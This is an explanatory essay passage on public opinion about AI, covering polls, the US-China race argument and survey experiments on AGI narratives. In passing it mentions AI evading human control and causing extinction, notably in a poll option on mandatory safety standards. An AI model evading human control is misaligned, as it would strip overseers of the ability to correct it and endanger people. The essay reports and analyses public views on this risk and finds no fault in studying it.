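Their answers also changed with the question. When Slingshot asked about AI in war in general, after describing Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons, people tended to oppose it. When it then described how the military had used AI to find more than 2,000 targets in Iran, at a speed that would otherwise have been impossible, more people supported the practice than opposed it. The second question presented the military somewhat favorably, but people with firm opinions should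 have been less swayed by it.

People who say they know more about AI tend to worry about it more, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain the worry. Half of those who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. The first group was also much more likely to be excited. The Future of Life Institute similarly found that people who knew more about AI saw more benefits and more risks, and wanted tighter safeguards. At least in Quinnipiac's poll, respondents rated their own knowledge, and many may have overrated it. Still, if more Americans learn about superintelligence, they are more likely to feel strongly about it than to become calmer.

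### Using AI and accepting it

In April 2025, 37% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had used AI to research a topic they were curious about. Eleven months later, 51% said they had. Over the same period, the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Only 21% thought they could trust what AI told them most or almost all of the time.

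More people have tried AI, but fewer approve of it. It is less clear whether they use it more often. Quinnipiac asked what people had ever used AI for, so those who tried it once and stopped still count as users. Annenberg asked about the past month instead. The share using AI almost every day fell from 22% in late winter to 16% in the summer, while the share who hadn't used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Students on holiday may explain part of this, but use also fell among people over 65.

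In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. People who like AI use it more, and using it may also improve some people's opinion of it. But even among the heaviest users, as many expected AI to harm the country as to benefit it, 57% expected it to harm jobs, and 63% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

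One explanation is that people judge AI differently for themselves and for everyone else. In the ABC News poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society. YouGov found a wider gap, with 37% expecting a positive effect on their own lives and 17% on the economy. YouGov has seen the same pattern on many other topics. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete.

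People can also have good reasons to use a technology they wish had never arrived. A student whose classmates all use a chatbot may feel foolish doing without one, and an employee may have no choice. Stewart, the Utah teacher, regularly uses AI to create assignments but is deeply worried about what it does to children.

Using a chatbot is different from accepting the company behind it or wanting superintelligence, so a company's millions of users are not proof that the public has accepted AI. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific bodies, government regulators and independent scientific organisations.

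People who seem to accept AI are sometimes only resigned to it. About half of the institute's respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, though only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. Theusch expects self-driving trucks to take his job. A pollster could easily count him as having accepted AI, but he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

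### Why are Chinese respondents so optimistic?

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field, reported that more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of respondents in the United States. An essay in Asterisk cites these figures alongside a 2025 study by the University of Queensland and KPMG. In that study, 88% of Chinese respondents said they intentionally used AI, compared with 48% of American respondents, and 73% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust its output, compared with 52% of Americans.

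The simplest explanation is that many Chinese people have benefited from technology. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025. People who had never held a bank card went straight from cash to paying by phone. The government has also taught for decades that China suffered invasion and humiliation because it missed the industrial revolution. A slogan that Mao adapted from Stalin, "those who fall behind get beaten", still shapes how officials talk about new technology.

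Asterisk accepts both points but argues that they leave out fear. In the 1990s the Chinese government let much of its state industry shrink or collapse, and by the end of 1999 more than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs. In the industrial northeast, people often also lost the housing, medical care and social life their employers had provided. Meanwhile, coastal cities were getting rich, and those left behind were told they hadn't tried hard enough. The anthropologist Xiang Biao says people came away with a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the latest opportunity will be left out for good.

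On this account, AI is the latest opportunity that people in China fear missing. In 2023, more than 250,000 people there paid for basic AI courses because they were terrified of becoming obsolete. In 2026, thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, and people kept installing it after official warnings about its security. People in those queues would probably have told a pollster that AI was beneficial, even if they were there because they feared being left behind. Asterisk also cites a survey in which 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs.

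This account is persuasive about why people rush to adopt AI, but less so about why they say they like it. Fear of falling behind and the belief that nobody can stop AI are also common in America, but Americans who feel this way tend to tell pollsters that AI is bad. Asterisk's explanation is that Americans who want to regulate or pause AI still think they can steer it, whereas Chinese workers in the 1990s could not steer the changes they faced. But Theusch doesn't think Americans can steer AI, and he isn't optimistic about it either.

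Other countries are a better test of whether fear explains China's optimism about AI. The 2025 edition of the AI Index found that 80% of people in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought AI products did more good than harm, close to China's 83% that year. Neither country went through China's mass layoffs or taught its official history. Optimism that widespread needs a more general explanation, and a good candidate is that people grew up while technology visibly improved daily life. Fear may still explain part of China's enthusiasm. Comparing the northeast with the southern coast, which had a very different 1990s, would help show how much, but Asterisk offers no polling by region.

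The survey method probably exaggerates the gap as well. Earlier editions of the index took these figures from Ipsos, which polls online and warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, though 49% were willing to say they expected AI to replace jobs.

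Asterisk's best point is that asking whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks can't separate people who are delighted with AI from people who think they must not miss out on it. The question also doesn't cover superintelligence, so somebody in Shenzhen who loves a translation app but would be horrified by a machine that outsmarts everyone counts as an optimist.

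## Where did the argument about racing China come from, and do people accept it?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and the usual reply in Washington is that China won't slow down if America does. The reasoning is that advanced AI will give the leading country a lasting military and economic advantage and that China is determined to get it, so an American slowdown would let China take the lead. AI companies make a similar "better us than them" argument about their competitors.

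### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this case in more detail than most. China's military, the People's Liberation Army, hopes to overtake America's through what its strategists call "intelligentization", and already uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects that a government with a better model could use it militarily "in weeks, not years". Better AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a country ahead in AI would also get ahead in other technologies.

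Anthropic is also worried about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and arrest everyone else, which limits what they can do. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data to repress people on a scale officers couldn't have managed alone. More powerful AI could replace many of the remaining officers.

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the American government has stopped Chinese labs from getting banned chips and from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese labs are only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks the close race would be more dangerous, because companies under pressure would release models with less testing and governments would be reluctant to regulate them.

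Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness*. He wanted America to race now and build a big enough lead that it could "cash in" part of it later, when it would slow down and use the time to make superintelligence safe.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that this plan would work, because it assumes that China would let America reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that America would then use its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration has shown little interest in doing that. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in America. The objection about safety work seems the most damaging, because the lead wouldn't make anyone safer unless America used it for that work.

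### From a Chinese plan to American policy

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer investigation published in May 2026, traces American fears of losing an AI race back to that year and describes how companies used those fears.

Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when calling for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800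 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

The argument also spread through government commissions and think tanks. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to the equipment and the most advanced chips. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces much of this work to a few people who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford.

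After ChatGPT came out, senior officials took up three ideas already familiar in the AI safety community: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a decisive advantage. These ideas gave competition with China a specific goal, which was to build AGI first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Seven years earlier, Altman had accused China of running such a project.

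Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. On the same day DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to alarm its American competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same.

In February 2025 the White House invited suggestions for a national AI plan. OpenAI (2025) replied in March that the Chinese Community Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and used China to support many different requests. It wanted Congress to protect companies from state laws on the safety of frontier models, arguing that states could enforce these more easily against American firms than Chinese ones. It also wanted to keep training on copyrighted material, saying that Chinese labs probably had the same data and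 wouldn't respect the owners' rights anyway. In another submission in October, OpenAI (2025) called electricity "a strategic asset".

The administration's *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, declared that America was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Asia Times quotes the plan's opening comparison, "Just like we won the space race". The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of data centres and more government use of AI, all of which OpenAI had wanted. Trump was still posting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

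Both administrations wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about how. Biden's officials tried to keep advanced chips out of China. Sacks said winning meant the world ran on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI to use American chips rather than have China develop its own. The companies were divided too. Amodei said at a 2025 conference that selling the chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips needed export controls but saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. People who accept the argument about China therefore still have to decide whether to sell chips to China, and many of those advising them make chips or need them.

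### Did the companies persuade the officials?

The industry has promoted the argument about racing China. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran similar advertisements a year later. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, and finds that several senators linked lightly regulated AI to American values after industry witnesses had done so. But the senators may have believed this before the hearings, so the speaking order is weak evidence that the witnesses persuaded them.

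American officials also had evidence of their own. In the 2017 plan, quoted by the Lowy Institute, China's government promised to integrate AI with "the economy, society and national defence". Officials had reason to find this alarming even without lobbying. The Pentagon was already working on military AI when the plan came out, and had started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, in April 2017.

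The export controls are also hard to explain as a favour to industry, because they cost American chipmakers a lot of sales. Nvidia has called them "misguided". Officials also seem to have believed the argument in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who had many background conversations with Biden's senior staff and said they were "unusually blunt in private" that every move was meant to stop China from getting ahead.

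Some of the organisations that influenced these officials shared a funder with the AI safety community. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET and another think tank, RAND, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had once given OpenAI $30 million, but its main concern was catastrophic risk rather than profit. It also funds Transformer, which criticises the policy that these think tanks shaped. Transformer's investigation isn't neutral, since it draws on a paper that its reporter wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and one of the best-known critics of the race narrative.

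It seems officials could see for themselves that China wanted to lead in AI. But Silicon Valley and the AI safety community probably gave them the idea that the contest would end with AGI, since China's government hadn't said so.

### What does China want?

China's official plans focus much more on using AI than on reaching AGI. Transformer reports that the country's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It is meant to spread AI through industry, help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does mention general AI, but only in cautious language about exploring "development paths". The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

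Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies were mostly running "several different AI races", including one to make models more efficient. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Transformer that he doesn't find the "epic, messianic narrative" of American AGI in most Chinese discussions.

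But some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do want AGI. They spend far less on it than American companies, though this may be because they can't get enough chips. Kwan Yee Ng, who works for an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for labs with fewer chips and less money. Her explanation helps supporters of export controls as much as critics, because China might become more ambitious if it had plenty of chips.

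China could also threaten other countries with better drones and cyberattacks, without trying to build AGI. Anthropic makes this easier to argue in its paper by saying that there is no finish line and warning that the word "race" can wrongly suggest one. Later in the paper, though, it calls the contest "in large part a race for compute".

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes how quickly any lead would matter. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. China is also slow to adopt some technologies it makes well. It has huge cloud computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, export controls look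 worse, because China would have time to build its own chip industry.

Ding, who grew up evangelical, compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and its two-year window to a prophecy of the end times. One reader replied that Ding hadn't seriously considered that AI might improve itself very quickly. How fast AI spreads may also depend on what it is used for. An army has to buy drones, train people and change its tactics, but software can spread much faster. With help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. A hostile government could have used the same ability to attack.

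### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that both an AI race and talk of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the race between America and China began as a fiction, because "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". In his view, the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. But if American leaders act as though China is racing, China may decide that it has to race.

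*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses game theory to explain why beliefs about a rival matter. It starts from the assumption, made by proponents of racing, that superintelligence would give a country decisive military power. A rival would then have a strong reason to attack before the superintelligence was finished. The winner might also lose control of the superintelligence, or lose its democracy to whoever controlled it. If these dangers are big enough, winning the race is worse than having no race.

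A simple example, with invented numbers, shows what follows. Suppose a country scores 4 points if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Let *p* be the chance that its rival will hold back. The average scores are:

- **Holding back:** 4*p*
- **Racing:** 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Holding back is better whenever *p*, the chance that the rival holds back, is more than one half. A government that puts this chance at 60% should hold back, but if advisers persuade it that the chance is only 40%, it should race. Its rival can reason the same way, so both may race and get 1 point each when they could have had 4. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

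If racing alone is instead worth 5 points, racing scores 4*p* + 1, which is always more than the 4*p* for holding back, so trust makes no difference. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is closer to how many proponents see the contest. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the winner could control what it had built.

Some evidence suggests that American policy has pushed China to compete harder. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how export controls made Chinese AI more expensive and how Chinese developers adapted with more efficient models and software. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American controls corner China and lead it to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. American rhetoric alone may also have had an effect. When the Action Plan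 came out during an AI conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that its first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

Anthropic rightly replies that China launched its main programmes for building a domestic chip industry years before the export controls, so the controls can't have created that ambition. It also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which suggests the controls are still working.

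It is difficult to prove that the race is self-fulfilling. If China started a huge AGI project tomorrow, critics of the race argument would blame American provocation, and its proponents would say they had been right about China all along. But America hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race for survival. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

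### How much do Americans care about leading?

Americans mostly want their country to lead in AI, but many don't feel strongly about it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a survey, conducted from June 22 to 28, that asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI.

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
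|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Men | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 36% | 25% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |
| No bachelor's degree | 39% | 35% | 24% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 35% | 29% |

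Age makes the biggest difference. Adults under 30 were the least likely to consider leadership very important, while people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so.

A year earlier, RAND had asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% gave it at least a 6 and 37% gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public's answer to whether AI was a "must-win" contest was "a resounding yes". Pew's figure of 43% is much lower than RAND's 72%, but 77% of Pew's respondents thought leadership was at least somewhat important. The two results are fairly close, and the headline figure depends on which answers the pollster counts as important.

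RAND also tried to find out why people wanted America to lead. People who said they were more familiar with AI thought leadership was more important, even after RAND allowed for age, sex and education. But familiarity made little difference to how worried they were about China leading. RAND infers that many people want America to lead because they see opportunities in AI, while their worry about China comes from a broader sense of rivalry. This is plausible, though people rated their own familiarity, and enthusiasm for AI could explain both their familiarity and their wish for America to lead. The rivalry also has limits, since DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app on both Apple's and Google's stores after its release.

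### Stricter rules or the lead over China?

People can rate something as important without giving anything up, so RAND's and Pew's questions don't show what people would sacrifice for it. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would prefer stricter rules for AI even if this might give China the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority did. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them favored the rules than opposed them.

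Change Research's March 2025 survey is the best evidence that people hold both views at once. Majorities wanted to maintain America's lead and slow down China's AI development, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. These views don't contradict each other. Most people also want both lower taxes and better hospitals, and only have to rank them when they can't have both.

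Another poll is weaker evidence for a similar point. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), a Semafor article, reported that more Americans supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens, paid for the poll. Comparing the popularity of two goals also doesn't show which one people would choose if the goals conflicted. If 80% of people supported guardrails and 70% supported leading China, at least half would support both, and all of those people might choose beating China over guardrails.

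So a senator who wants fewer rules and one who wants more can both cite a survey accurately, the first using RAND and the second using Change Research. But only Change Research asked about the choice the senators disagree about.

Even that choice may have meant different things to different people. Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought America was, though Anthropic and most other observers put American models ahead. People who believe China is ahead don't think America has a lead to lose, which makes stricter rules an easier choice. Other voters may not believe that safety rules would make America lose its lead.

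Supporters of the race could fairly object that "the lead in AI" sounds like a commercial prize, when their argument is about military power and the spread of dictatorship. Voters might choose differently if a pollster described those dangers. But the question also leaves out an option that critics of the race prefer, in which America and China adopt stricter rules together.

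## Do stories about AGI change what people support?

Supporters of the race with China think more voters would put America's lead ahead of safety rules if they understood the military danger. People who want a pause count on warnings of extinction to win support, and company leaders count on promises of cures and prosperity. Polls alone can't show whether any of these stories changes what people support. For example, people who say they know a lot about AI tend to worry about it more, but perhaps they read about it because they were already worried.

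A survey experiment avoids this problem. Researchers divide a sample at random, give each group a different text (or none) and ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, large groups start out nearly alike. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference.

### The arms race story

In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether news stories about AI change what people support, and reported the results in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told 2,000 American adults that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. Some people read nothing else, and the rest read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a senior security official and urged America to invest heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase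 the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated.

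Only the Musk article had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead may have failed because everyone had already read that a race was under way. The difference between Hawking's warning, which failed, and Musk's is harder to explain. Readers may have found Musk more convincing, or the result may be chance. Testing three articles against two statements gives six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The experiment also predates ChatGPT by four years, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

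### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Many critics of the AI safety community say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

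Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, present harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group that saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style.

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. The best evidence that the headlines distract from present harms came from the second experiment, where people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed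 statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment.

Warnings of extinction probably don't crowd out other worries, at least right after someone reads a few headlines. But even if people can worry about two things at once, a regulator with a small staff may have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

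### An hour at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book event to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for another 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event could be matched.

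The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Those who knew only a little about the subject changed most. Nine of these 15 people gave a higher answer afterwards, while none of the ten self-described experts did.

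This is weak evidence about the public, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so there was little room for that figure to rise (it reached 96%).

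The study also had no control group. Some people might have changed their answers just because they had thought about the question for an hour, or because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the talk would look more persuasive than it was. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. A lottery for seats would have made a much better test, since the organisers could have compared the winners with the losers a few weeks later.

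Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* from people who hadn't sought out the subject. They paid Americans to read packets of articles about AI, and 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet on catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Afterwards these readers thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The researchers calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had changed people's views of AI's effect on society than if it hadn't. For confidence in safety testing, the figure was 37. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence that views changed, so they don't show how much views changed.

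There was no clear evidence that readers became more worried about losing control of AI, even after the packet's several pages about catastrophe, and their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The result on safety testing is less certain than it looks because readers answered different questions before and after reading the packet. Like Kestin and Soares, Hou and colleagues compared readers only with their own earlier answers.

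In the main part of the study, which had proper comparison groups, the other 718 participants read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the systems in human terms, for example by mentioning how they "think", and others did not. The wording made little or no difference. People seem to respond more to a text's claims about AI than to whether it makes AI sound human.

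### Soon, inevitable or abundant?

Company leaders often present AGI as inevitable, but nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether hearing this makes people accept it. The closest is a study by Zhang and Anil Menon on how people respond to hearing that powerful AI is coming soon. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with each group given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group got no date.

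According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier forecast dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three forecasts did increase worry about unemployment, but not support for any of these policies. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable. If so, some people may not believe a campaigner who says that AGI is two years away, even if the forecast is right. An early date might be more believable today, after two more years of progress.

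There doesn't seem to be an experiment on the full promise of abundance from AGI either, but Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested a more modest promise in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's statement that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs. Some read that the technology would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and some read a balanced statement that combined both. A control group read nothing.

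In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The table gives the effect of each statement, in percentage points, compared with that group.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Makes a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | no clear effect |
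| Willing to sign a petition about AI | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear effect |

The statements changed people's arguments more than their support for action. Even the gloomy one did not make people more willing to sign a petition. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did, so saying yes in a survey is a poor guide to what people will do.

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views. This is the best evidence on how long such effects last. Small effects may have remained, since with roughly 750 people in each group, the follow-up could easily have missed a difference of two or three points. An American presidential election and the collapse of the German government had also given people other things to think about. But the original effects were probably larger than they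 would be outside the study, because participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and few voters listen to a politician that carefully.

Beliefs can change much more than policy views. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans short texts about AI's effect on the environment, or no text. On a scale from −100 to 100, a positive text raised people's opinion of that effect by 21 points and a negative one lowered it by 29. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about five points on a scale of the same length, and the positive text's effect on support was too small to distinguish from chance.

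The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. But the text was largely about saving energy in buildings, so it had practically made the case for that subsidy. A story seems to raise support for a policy more when the policy follows directly from the story. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference.

### Changing the question instead of the mind

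Campaigners can also get different results by changing the choices they offer. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation but calls its research independent, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from volunteer online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight "framings", but some of these were different policies. Testing models for threats to national security got 59%, and mandatory safety standards got 78% when the only alternative was no regulation.

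Support for bans depended on the alternative offered. A ban on AI more powerful than today's got 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when it was mandatory standards. A ban on local data centres, worded identically in both comparisons, got 57% against data centres with no AI-specific rules and 38% against data centres with guardrails.

People could have given these answers without changing their minds. Someone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no rules least would choose a ban over no rules but reject it when guardrails are an option. If the same people answered both questions about data centres, at least 19% of them must have done this. A headline that most voters want a ban would therefore be accurate but misleading.

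The institute also made its preferred option easy to like. The mandatory standards would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. A critic of regulation would probably have mentioned that the standards could hurt small companies or medical research.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method less vulnerable to this problem. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. A proposal could put safety or innovation first, give authority to governments or companies, and apply nationally or internationally. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers work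 out how much each feature matters without asking people directly.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. That was about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was clear in every country except China, where the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. It was strongest among people who thought AI was risky, so a story that made AI seem riskier might strengthen it. But Lundgren and Tallberg varied the policies, not the stories, and they asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war rather than superintelligence.

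### Which stories do people already believe?

A new story competes with what people already think. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for the main ways people make sense of AI in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts, and in 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found three recurring debates. The first, about method, is whether engineers design AI or it emerges from huge amounts of computing. The second is whether an AI system is a tool or a kind of mind. The third is moral, and is largely about whether to speed up or slow down AI development.

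These stories are in circulation, but they may not be the ones most people believe, because journalists, frequent Twitter users and AI professionals aren't typical of the public. Battiston and colleagues came closer to measuring what the public believes by asking participants, before showing them any statement, to describe in their own words what AI and automation were doing to jobs. A language model classified about 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced, 11% as optimistic and 29% as "don't know". Presumably even fewer people have a settled story about superintelligence than about jobs.

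Messages about jobs are also the ones Americans find most compelling. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 people random sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which was the most and least compelling. Messages about children came second to those about jobs, and messages about existential risk came last. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, but they are worried about existential risk themselves, so the result didn't favour their own concern. The method only ranks messages against each other, so even the top message might persuade nobody. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs tended to think it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw a reason for political action.

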